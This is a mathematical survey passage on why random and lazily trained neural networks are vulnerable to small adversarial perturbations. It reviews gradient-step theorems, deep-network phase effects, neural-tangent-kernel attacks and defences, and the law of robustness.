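Dividing the output by the length of its gradient gives the distance to the decision boundary only if the function is nearly linear over that distance. Between 2020 and 2026, several papers proved that most random networks of moderate depth are linear enough for this to hold. For any fixed input and almost any draw of the weights, moving the input by about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ against the gradient flips the sign of the output. These proofs do not extend to very deep networks, where the outcome depends on the phase.

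### A random linear function

Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, where the $n$ weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance $1/n$ and the input has length $\sqrt{n}$, so that its entries are of order 1. The output is then a standard Gaussian variable. The gradient is $w$, whose length is very close to 1.

A step of length $r$ along or against $w$ changes the output by about $r$, which is enough to flip the sign if $|f(x)| < r$. This happens with probability 68% for $r = 1$, 95% for $r = 2$ and 99.7% for $r = 3$. These probabilities do not depend on $n$, but the input gets longer as $n$ grows, so the same step becomes a smaller fraction of its length. A step of length 3 is 11% of the length of an MNIST digit with 784 entries, and 0.8% of the length of a color photograph with 224 × 224 pixels.

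### Three bounds that make a proof

The same argument works for a nonlinear network if there are constants $a$ and $C$ for which three bounds hold:

- the output is not too large: $|f(x)| \le a$;
- the gradient is not too short: $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \ge C$;
- the gradient is nearly constant: $\|\nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le C/3$ for every $v$ of length at most $2a/C$.

Suppose $f(x)$ is positive and the attacker takes a straight step of length $2a/C$ against the gradient. Throughout the step, the output falls at a rate of at least $C - C/3 = 2C/3$ per unit of distance. The total fall is at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the output ends up negative. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* uses these constants, and most earlier proofs follow the same pattern.

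The first two bounds follow from the mean-field averages, since the output has variance $q^L$ and the squared gradient has mean $\sigma_w^2\chi^{L-1}$. In a wide network of fixed depth, the output and the squared gradient both stay of order 1 with high probability. It is harder to show that the gradient is nearly constant.

### Why the gradient hardly changes

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyzed networks with one hidden layer,

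$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\phi''(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j w_j^{T},$$

where each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random. Along a fixed direction $u$, each term of the second derivative contains the factor $(w_j\cdot u)^2$, which is of order $1/n$. The random signs make the sum of $N$ terms only about $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as one term, and the prefactor cancels that growth. The second derivative along $u$ is therefore of order $1/n$, and choosing the worst of all directions raises it to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

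Moving the input by a distance $R$ thus changes the gradient by about $R/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This change is small compared with the gradient as long as $R$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$, the length of the input. Over longer distances the function may be very complicated, but the attacker only needs to move the input by about 1.

ReLU needs a different argument because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A unit switches if its pre-activation has opposite signs at $x$ and $x+v$. For random weights and a fixed $v$, the probability is the angle between $x$ and $x+v$ divided by π. With 784 inputs and a change of length 3, at most 3.4% of the units switch, which alters the gradient by about a quarter of its length. With 150,528 inputs, the number in a 224 × 224 color photograph, the gradient changes by about 7% of its length. An attacker chooses $v$ after seeing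 the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues had to control all perturbations at once. They covered the neighborhood with a fine grid and bounded how many units can switch between grid points.

### Fully connected networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind. Adi Shamir and colleagues had earlier shown that an attacker can change a ReLU network's answer by changing only a few input entries, but they did not limit the size of each change. Daniely and Schacham illustrate the problem with a linear classifier whose weights are at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, whose input entries lie between −1 and 1, and whose output is at least 1. To change the answer by altering only a fixed number of entries, an attacker must move at least one of them by order $\sqrt{n}$, far outside the permitted range.

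Their own theorem limits the Euclidean length of the change, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof needs the gradient to stay long, but not to be nearly constant. A random matrix that sharply reduces the dimension maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius, even if only a constant fraction of its columns remain active. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so it cannot become short anywhere near $x$. An attacker who follows the gradient continuously therefore flips the output's sign within a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

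This result holds for any distribution of inputs, whereas the arguments based on concentration of measure depend on assumptions about the data. Daniely and Schacham consider their setting more relevant because people recognize images without being fooled by tiny changes. A robust classifier evidently exists for such data, so the fragility must come from the network.

Bubeck and colleagues removed the requirement of narrowing layers for networks with one hidden layer and replaced the continuous path with a single step. For ReLU, they also found a direction that works for every input. The derivative of ReLU is $(1 + \operatorname{sign} h)/2$, so the gradient splits into two parts,

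$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}\sum_j a_j w_j + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}\sum_j a_j w_j\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j\cdot x),$$

and the first does not depend on $x$. The two parts are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. An attacker who moves only along the first part, forward or backward depending on the sign of the output, therefore needs a step about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. This may be related to the "universal" perturbations that researchers have found in trained networks, which fool a network on many different images.

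Bubeck and colleagues supported the theorem with simulations, testing 100 random networks on 100 random inputs each for many combinations of input dimension and width. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped every output once dimension and width both exceeded about 50. The simulations also went beyond the theorem to networks with up to six hidden layers, which behaved the same way, although the dimensions needed to flip every output grew with depth.

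Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed depth. They wrote the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, where each term isolates the effect of units switching in that layer. How hard a term is to control depends on the narrowest layer below it, because a ball of inputs has at most that many dimensions once it has passed through this bottleneck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the relative size of the successful step is at most

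$$C^{L}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The constants in this theorem are far from practical. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(C'\ell\,\ln N_{\max})^{240\,\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $N_{\max}$ is the largest width (or the input dimension, if larger) and $C'$ is another constant. Even for one hidden layer, this means more than $10^{700}$ units. The simulations with 50 units suggest that the requirement comes from the method of proof and not from the networks.

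### Arbitrary widths

Both one-step theorems limit how fast the width can grow with the input dimension, which left open whether extremely wide networks, and the Gaussian process itself, might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that they are not. Their theorem covers nearly all activations and any width that goes to infinity with $n$. They avoided the earlier restrictions by proving near-linearity only along the gradient instead of in a whole ball around the input.

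The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the same weights as the function. For one hidden layer, let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, $a$ the vector of output weights and $g = Wx$ the pre-activations. The gradient is $W^T D a$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\phi'(g_j)$. If $D$ were independent of $W$, this vector would be Gaussian once its length was fixed. Montanari and Wu observed that $D$ depends on $W$ only through $g$, which describes how $W$ acts on the single direction $x$. They therefore split the weights into

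$$W = \frac{g\,x^T}{n} + W_\perp,$$

where $W_\perp$ acts only on directions perpendicular to $x$ and is independent of $g$. Once $g$ is known, $W_\perp$ is still a fresh Gaussian matrix. Repeating this trick gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step.

In the limit, their result implies that a step of length $r$ flips the sign with probability

$$P\left(|z| < r\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(g)^2]}}\,\right),$$

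where $z$ and $g$ are now standard Gaussian variables. For ReLU the square root is 1, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as a random linear function. For tanh it is 1.09, which makes the network slightly easier to fool.

The scale of the input can matter. Montanari and Wu give the example $\phi(h) = \max(0, h-1)$ with an input much shorter than $\sqrt{n}$. All pre-activations are then well below 1, so every unit outputs zero and a small change to the input has no effect.

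### Convolutional networks

Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights, its full weight matrix does not have independent entries. Two papers deal with this in different ways.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves its stronger result for odd activations such as tanh, for which $\phi(-h) = -\phi(h)$. Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The remaining layers can have any structure, width and depth, as long as their weights are independent of the first layer's and their activations are also odd.

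The proof uses symmetry rather than the gradient. Rotating the channels of the input (the numbers stored at each position) has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and rotating those weights leaves their distribution unchanged. The network's output on a given image therefore has the same distribution as its output on a randomly rotated copy. Because the network is odd (negating the input negates the output), exactly half of the rotated copies with nonzero output have a positive output, and in high dimensions nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign.

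This argument shows that an adversarial example exists but not how to find it. With $c$ channels at each of $p$ positions, if there are at least as many channels as positions, the relative distance for a typical input is about $1/\sqrt{cp}$, or $1/\sqrt{n}$. Otherwise it is $1/c$, which is too large to be useful for photographs with three color channels.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a better bound on the distance and again uses a gradient step to reach it. For an input whose entries are at most 1 in size, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are also well away from zero, this length is of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, which matches the lower bound for random networks. The proof relies on a Fourier decomposition. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately,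 so its matrix splits into small blocks whose singular values can be bounded with standard random-matrix theory. The result needs more conditions, including a fixed depth, a large number of positions and a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU but not its smooth variants.

| Theorem | Networks | Widths | What flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the last | following the gradient |
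| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | less than exponential in $n$; for ReLU, also above about $n\ln^2 n$ | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | nearly any activation, fixed depth | any, if all go to infinity | one step |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* | convolutional first layer, odd activations, any depth | any | an unspecified perturbation |
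| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | channels must not increase much between layers | one step |

### Very deep networks

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. They considered ReLU networks without biases, with at least $n^3$ layers and suitably large widths. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between the outputs at any two inputs of equal length is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. For large $n$ the output then has the same sign everywhere, so there are no adversarial examples.

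For an MNIST digit, $n^3$ is about 480 million layers. One-step attacks probably fail much earlier, as a rough calculation for infinitely wide networks shows. If two inputs of equal length start at a small angle θ, iterating the ReLU correlation map gives a correlation after $L$ layers of about

$$1 - \frac{\theta^2/2}{(1 + L\theta/3\pi)^2}.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to θ determines how well the gradient at one input predicts the output at the other. A gradient step whose length is a fraction θ of the input's length changes the output on average by about

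$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\theta}{(1 + L\theta/3\pi)^3}$$

standard deviations. For very short steps this is the linear prediction, $\sqrt{n}\,\theta$. For longer steps the effect levels off and then declines, with a maximum of about $1.4\sqrt{n}/L$. With 784 inputs, the best single step changes the output by about 2 standard deviations at 20 layers, enough to flip roughly 95% of inputs. At 100 layers it changes the output by only 0.4 standard deviations, enough for about 30%.

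One gradient step fails in these networks because the gradient does not stay nearly constant along the step. The function becomes a constant with small, steep ripples, so a step along the gradient only climbs or descends one ripple. The size of the output and the length of the gradient do not explain the failure, because their ratio is the same at every depth.

Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, describe the same behavior for infinitely wide networks on a sphere. They distinguish three regimes, corresponding to the ordered phase, the edge of chaos and the chaotic phase. ReLU networks belong to the middle one. As depth increases, these networks converge in mean square to a constant function, but their derivatives do not converge.

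For a Gaussian function of fixed variance on a sphere, the expected area of the decision boundary is proportional to the expected length of the gradient. In deep ReLU networks, the expected area therefore stays the same at every depth, even though fewer networks have a boundary as depth increases. The few that still do must have extremely crumpled boundaries.

In the chaotic phase, the expected boundary area grows with depth as $\chi^{L/2}$, and the function oscillates at ever higher frequencies. A tanh network without biases is odd, so at any depth it is positive on half of the sphere and negative on the other half, and adversarial examples always exist. Montanari and Wu conjecture that a single gradient step is likely to miss them because the function becomes so rough, but this probably depends on how the attacker chooses the step size. A step of fixed length will overshoot once the function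 oscillates over shorter distances. But the distance to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, and in the infinite-width limit the correlation function near 1 keeps its shape apart from a rescaling of distance. A step shortened by a factor of $\chi^{L/2}$ should therefore still work for large $n$. It is unclear whether it also works in deep networks of realistic width.

In the ordered phase, the result again depends on whether the network has biases. A deep tanh network with biases gives outputs of the same sign for nearly every input, so there is usually no adversarial example to find. Without biases, the network becomes almost linear, and one gradient step is enough to flip the output's sign at any depth.

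### The steepest slope anywhere

The gradient-step theorems apply to one fixed input at a time, while the Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope over all inputs. In a ReLU network with He initialization, the gradient at a fixed input has length of order 1, so the Lipschitz constant measures how much steeper the function can be elsewhere.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* determines the Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer up to a constant factor, whatever the width or biases. For deeper networks, its upper bound contains a factor of $(3\sqrt{2})^L$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, while its lower bound does not grow with depth. At 20 layers, that factor is about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025)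 closes this gap for wide networks without biases by showing that the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is 2.0 for 20 layers and 2.4 for 100. Such networks therefore have no hidden regions of extreme sensitivity, though the theorem requires a width of at least order $nL^6\ln(eL)$.

The worst input can still be very different from a typical one if the attacker's budget is an ℓ1 norm, where the largest entry of the gradient matters. At a typical input with 784 entries, the largest entry is about 13% of the gradient's length. Dirksen and colleagues found that, in any dimension, there is an input where the largest entry is comparable to the gradient's length. The ℓ1 Lipschitz constant is therefore much larger than the output's sensitivity to a one-pixel change at a typical image.

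### What remains open for trained networks

All these proofs rely on the weights being independent of the input, which is no longer true after training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training, and whether this is why they are fragile.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units per hidden layer, to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. Every image was scaled to length 28. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of the 1,000 test cases, as the theory of random networks would suggest. But they used many small steps, so the experiment does not show that the gradient is nearly constant.

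Experiments on larger trained networks suggest that they are not linear over the range of an attack. In the curvature experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 20 gradient steps did far more damage to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network than one step with the same pixel limit. If the network were linear, the one-step attack, which used only the signs of the gradient's entries, would already have been the best possible attack under that limit.

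Adversarial training widens the difference. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained against one-step attacks can resist them and still fail against multi-step attacks, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. Near-linearity cannot fully explain why such networks are fragile, because if it did, one step would be enough to fool them.

Theorems about trained networks exist only for special cases. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are fragile if they fit their training set perfectly and the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for MNIST. Another tractable case is the kernel regime, where the weights stay close to their random initial values.

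## Wide networks trained close to their initial weights

Training can change a very wide network's output completely while hardly moving any individual weight. In this kernel regime, a formula gives the trained network's output in terms of the training data and a kernel that depends on the statistics of the initial weights. The mean-field quantities therefore still matter after training, and the fragility of random networks usually persists. The exceptions show how much of that fragility comes from the initial weights.

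### The neural tangent kernel

Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of a network with a single output $f(x)$, and let the training set consist of $m$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error changes the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, then changes at the rate

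$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Theta(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function Θ is called the neural tangent kernel and measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In general, Θ changes during training because the gradients depend on θ. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that in infinitely wide networks with suitable scaling, Θ stays at its initial value, which is the same for almost every draw of the weights.

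With Θ fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the list of training inputs, $Y$ the vector of labels and $f_0$ the network's output before training. Then

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential goes to zero and the network fits every training label. The trained function is the initial random function plus a weighted sum of kernel functions centered on the training examples.

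The scale of a finite network's output partly determines whether it behaves like this. If a large constant multiplies the output, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so training is nearly linear, or "lazy". Smaller output scales promote feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this dependence as a central finding of the infinite-width analyses that also holds at finite width.

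### How the phases affect the trained network

The tangent kernel has a recursion much like that of the Gaussian-process kernel $K$. If each weight is $\sigma_w/\sqrt{N}$ times a trainable number of typical size 1, and each bias is $\sigma_b$ times such a number, then $\Theta^1 = K^1$ and

$$\Theta^l(x,x') = K^l(x,x') + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')]\;\Theta^{l-1}(x,x').$$

The first term comes from the parameters of layer $l$ and the second from all the earlier layers. For two equal inputs whose signal has reached its settled length, the factor in the second term is χ, which gives

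$$\Theta^L(x,x) = q^*\,(1 + \chi + \chi^2 + \dots + \chi^{L-1}).$$

For 20 layers, the sum is 4.9 at χ = 0.8, 20 at χ = 1 and 187 at χ = 1.2.

For two different inputs, the slope of the correlation map at their current correlation replaces χ. In the chaotic phase, that slope is below 1 after enough layers, so $\Theta(x,x')$ stays bounded while $\Theta(x,x)$ grows exponentially with depth. A very deep chaotic network therefore memorizes each training example separately. An example's label has little influence beyond a distance of about $\chi^{-L/2}$ times the length of the input, which is also the scale on which the untrained network varies. In the ordered phase, all entries of the kernel become nearly equal, and the network learns the differences between examples extremely slowly.

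For ReLU networks without biases, every term of $\Theta^L$ contains exactly $L$ factors of $\sigma_w^2$, so changing the weight variance multiplies the whole kernel by a constant. This constant cancels in $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, so the fully trained function depends on the weight variance only through $f_0$. The decisions of the untrained network do not depend on the weight variance.

### An attack that does not need the weights

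Since the formula contains no trained weights, an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can compute the input gradient before training starts. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned this into an attack. They left out $f_0$, and moved each input entry by ε according to

$$\tilde x = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i)\Big), \qquad \alpha = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)Y.$$

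This is the fast gradient sign method with the kernel's gradient in place of the network's.

They tested it on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units, in which only the hidden weights changed during training. The kernel is then simple:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \Big(\frac12 - \frac{\angle(x,x')}{2\pi}\Big)\,x\cdot x'.$$

The bracket is the fraction of hidden units that are active for both inputs. The networks learned either to classify the ten MNIST digits or to tell cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10, over 100,000 passes through the data with small steps. Pixels changed by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

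Throughout training, the gradients from the kernel pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the real networks. The kernel attack lowered accuracy about as much as an attack with full access to the weights, and by the end of training both reduced it to 0%. The agreement between the gradients is better evidence that the theory describes these networks than the 0% accuracy is, because perturbations of this size often fool networks they were not designed for. The agreement also suggests one reason adversarial examples transfer. Networks with different random seeds had gradients clustered around the kernel's, so a perturbation that fools one is likely to fool the others.

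The experiment also shows that removing the random initial function $f_0$ is not enough to make a network robust on these images. The kernel predictor has no such function, yet the same small perturbations fool it.

### Robust and non-robust features

The kernel matrix of the training set has eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. Tsilivis and Kempe used them to write the fully trained predictor as a sum of $m$ functions,

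$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^{T}Y.$$

They treated each function as a feature and tested it on its own as a classifier. A feature is useful if it predicts the labels of new images better than guessing, and robust if it keeps some of that accuracy under attack. They adapted these definitions from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

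The kernels of ordinary architectures contain both kinds of feature. In the car-and-airplane task, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and visually recognizable. One seemed to represent the image's dominant color and another horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but looked like noise and lost almost all their accuracy under attack. Fully connected and convolutional kernels gave similar leading features.

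During training, the component with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ approaches its final value as $1 - e^{-\mu_i t}$, so the network first learns the robust features, which have the largest eigenvalues. This suggests keeping only the robust features as a defense. When Tsilivis and Kempe tried this on cars and airplanes, it gave some robustness, and an intermediate number of features worked best. On the ten MNIST digits, they could not get a useful classifier without losing the robustness.

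Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a more favorable result for early stopping. They considered regression with noisy labels in a fixed input dimension $n$, where an attacker may move the input by a distance $r$. If the true function has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the smallest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

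$$r^{\,2\min(1,s)} + m^{-2s/(2s+n)}.$$

The first term arises because the true function varies within the attacker's range, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from $m$ examples. Tangent-kernel networks achieve this rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the adversarial error diverges as the training set grows, because each neighborhood of radius $r$ eventually contains many training points and the attacker can move to the one with the largest label error. Hou and colleagues also give an example of a kernel method that fits its training data exactly and still predicts well on average, but has infinite adversarial error.

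The rate is of little use for images, because with $s = 2$ and $n = 784$, halving the second term takes about $2^{197}$ times as many examples.

### Fragility throughout the kernel regime

The gradient-step theorems for random networks need weights that do not depend on the input. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the result of Bubeck and colleagues to trained weights by proving it for all weights near the initial ones at once. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units,

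$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

with inputs of length 1, fixed random signs $a_j$ and initial weights of variance 1. Each vector $w_j$ may move by at most $C_0/\sqrt N$ for some constant $C_0$. For any fixed input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt n$ flips the output's sign for every permitted choice of trained weights. The theorem therefore covers any training method that stays within this range, including adversarial training.

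The proof again bounds the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient along the step. Moving every $w_j$ by $C_0/\sqrt N$ can change the output by up to $C_0$, because there are $N$ units and a prefactor of $1/\sqrt N$, and this is enough to fit the labels. The initial gradient has a length of order $\sqrt n$, and training in this range barely alters it. Only about $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ units can switch on or off at a given input, which changes the gradient by a fraction of about $N^{-1/4}$. The trained network therefore has an output of order 1 and a gradient whose length is still of order $\sqrt n$.

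Therefore, for any distribution of data on the unit sphere, every network in this range misclassifies at least 90% of inputs under attack. The theorem requires a width of at least $n^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{n^{0.24}}$. If that constant is 1, a width can meet both requirements only when inputs have more than about three million entries. So for images of ordinary size, the evidence has to come from experiments.

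Wang and colleagues trained such networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with images reduced to $n$ pixels, for $n$ between 25 and 784. They stopped training if any weight vector left the permitted range. Test error was always below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that changed the network's classification shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as predicted. They then used adversarial training and forced the weights back into the range after each update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0 = 10$, accuracy under attack fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than $5/\sqrt n$, which is 18% of the length of the image vector for a full-sized digit.

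Wang and colleagues also fixed the perturbation at 20% of the input's length and let the weights move farther. Once the permitted movement exceeded about $25/\sqrt N$, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. They suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the largest possible output grows with $C_0$, and the distance to the decision boundary can grow with it even while the kernel description holds. With 1,000 units, the movement is also small, at 0.79 compared with an initial weight vector of length 28.

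This theorem may be compatible with an earlier one that it seems to contradict. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network, with weights kept near their initial values, gets arbitrarily close to the best robust training loss available in that neighborhood. They also argued that this best loss is close to zero. But the neighborhood they need can grow exponentially with the input dimension, and the width must grow with it, whereas Wang and colleagues hold $C_0$ fixed and exclude exponentially wide networks. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the assumption behind the claim of near-zero loss is false, and add that a low robust loss on the training set would not imply robustness on new inputs.

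### Width, depth and average stability

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, asked how width, depth and initialization affect robustness in deep ReLU networks. Their measure, perturbation stability, is the average of

$$|\nabla f(x)\cdot r|$$

over inputs, initial weights and perturbations $r$ drawn at random from a ball of radius ε. (A larger value means a less stable network.) Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, point out that this captures average and not adversarial robustness. For a single output it is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_2/\sqrt n$, which for an MNIST digit is 35 times smaller than the effect of the worst perturbation of length ε.

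For He initialization, which has χ = 1, Zhu and colleagues bounded the ratio of this measure to ε by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3N}{n}}\;e^{-N/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs. As the width increases, the bound first rises and then falls to a constant. With 10 layers the peak is at 500 units. Earlier bounds had kept growing with the width, which had led some researchers to conclude that wide networks are less robust. For LeCun initialization, where $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the bound has an additional factor of $2^{-(L-2)/2}$, so depth appears to help.

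The experimental results matched these trends. In fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 16,384 units, trained on MNIST, the measure rose and then fell as width increased, at every depth. It increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization.

The apparent benefit of depth under LeCun initialization is probably not a gain in robustness. The extra factor in the bound arises only because perturbations shrink at χ = 1/2, and in a ReLU network the signal shrinks equally. In the infinite-width limit, the fully trained function is the same for both initializations apart from $f_0$. Zhu and colleagues note that the shrinking signal makes such deep networks difficult to train.

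They also compared lazy training with training from initial weights so small that they have to change greatly. In networks with two layers of weights, starting from small weights gave much smaller values of the measure, and these values fell steadily as width increased. Their theorem for this case covers only the early part of training, when the output may still be small too. Since the measure does not divide by the size of the output, the comparison is at best weak evidence that feature learning improves robustness.

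### The law of robustness

A separate line of theory relates robustness to the number of parameters. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 what they call a universal law of robustness. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $m$ noisy training examples more closely than the noise allows for the true function. If the inputs have length 1 and come from a distribution with the concentration property of a high-dimensional sphere, the model's Lipschitz constant is at least of order

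$$\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}}.$$

Fitting $m$ labels smoothly takes about $mn$ parameters, where $n$ is the input dimension, compared with about $m$ to fit them at all. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $mn$ is about 47 million. Gao and colleagues had found a similar gap in the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can robustly fit any $m$ examples must have a VC dimension at least of order $mn$.

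Later work removed the condition on the data. According to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $m^{1/n}$ for arbitrary bounded distributions. This bound barely constrains the model in high dimensions, since $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is 1.014. The paper also shows why smoothness doesn't guarantee robust performance on new data. If a model fits its training labels exactly, its robust training loss is at most $(\text{Lipschitz constant}\times r)^2$ for perturbations of length $r$, but its robust test loss is at least the variance of the label noise, so the minimum gap between the two losses grows as the model gets smoother.

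The law gives a necessary condition, and Bombari and colleagues asked when it is also sufficient. They measured sensitivity as $\|x\|_2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ for outputs of order 1, so the inverse of the sensitivity estimates the relative boundary distance. A random ReLU network has a sensitivity of about $\sqrt n$, whereas a robust model's sensitivity should not grow with $n$ or $m$.

Their results differ sharply between two models of a network with one hidden layer. In a random-features model, the hidden weights keep their random values and training adjusts only the output weights. This model's sensitivity is at least of order $m^{1/6}$ if the labels contain noise, the width is much larger than both $m$ and $n$, $m$ is well below $n^{3/2}$ (about 22,000 for MNIST), and the activation's average slope $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)]$ is not zero. This bound does not depend on the width, so adding units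 beyond a certain point does not help. For tanh, the measured sensitivity leveled off as the width grew.

The tangent-kernel model linearizes the network around its initial hidden weights. Bombari and colleagues proved that for even activations, such as $\phi(h) = h^2$, the model's sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{mn/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, when the number of units is at least comparable to $m$. This bound matches the universal law, so such a model becomes robust once it has somewhat more than $mn$ parameters. In their experiments with this model, the sensitivity for $h^2$ kept falling as the network grew, while for tanh it leveled off at a value about ten times as high.

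This appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' theorem, but the two papers initialize the network differently. Bombari and colleagues give every hidden unit a twin with the same weights and the opposite output sign, so the initial function $f_0$ and its gradient are zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues use independent signs, which leave a random function with a gradient of order $\sqrt n$ that lazy training cannot remove. Bombari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a zero initial output is necessary for robustness after lazy training. Hou and colleagues also cancel the initial output in this way.

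The positive result covers only cases with fewer training examples than input dimensions, which for MNIST means fewer than 784 examples. The proof assumes that the number of units is at most of order $n$, the input dimension, while robustness requires it to be much larger than $m$, the number of training examples. Bombari and colleagues describe the upper limit on the number of units as purely technical.

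### Gaussian-process posteriors and Bayesian networks

Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network leads to a similar formula. Given noise-free training values $Y$, the posterior of the network Gaussian process has mean and variance

$$K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}Y, \qquad K(x,x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

The mean is the tangent-kernel predictor without $f_0$ and with $K$ in place of Θ. It is also the average result of training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network.

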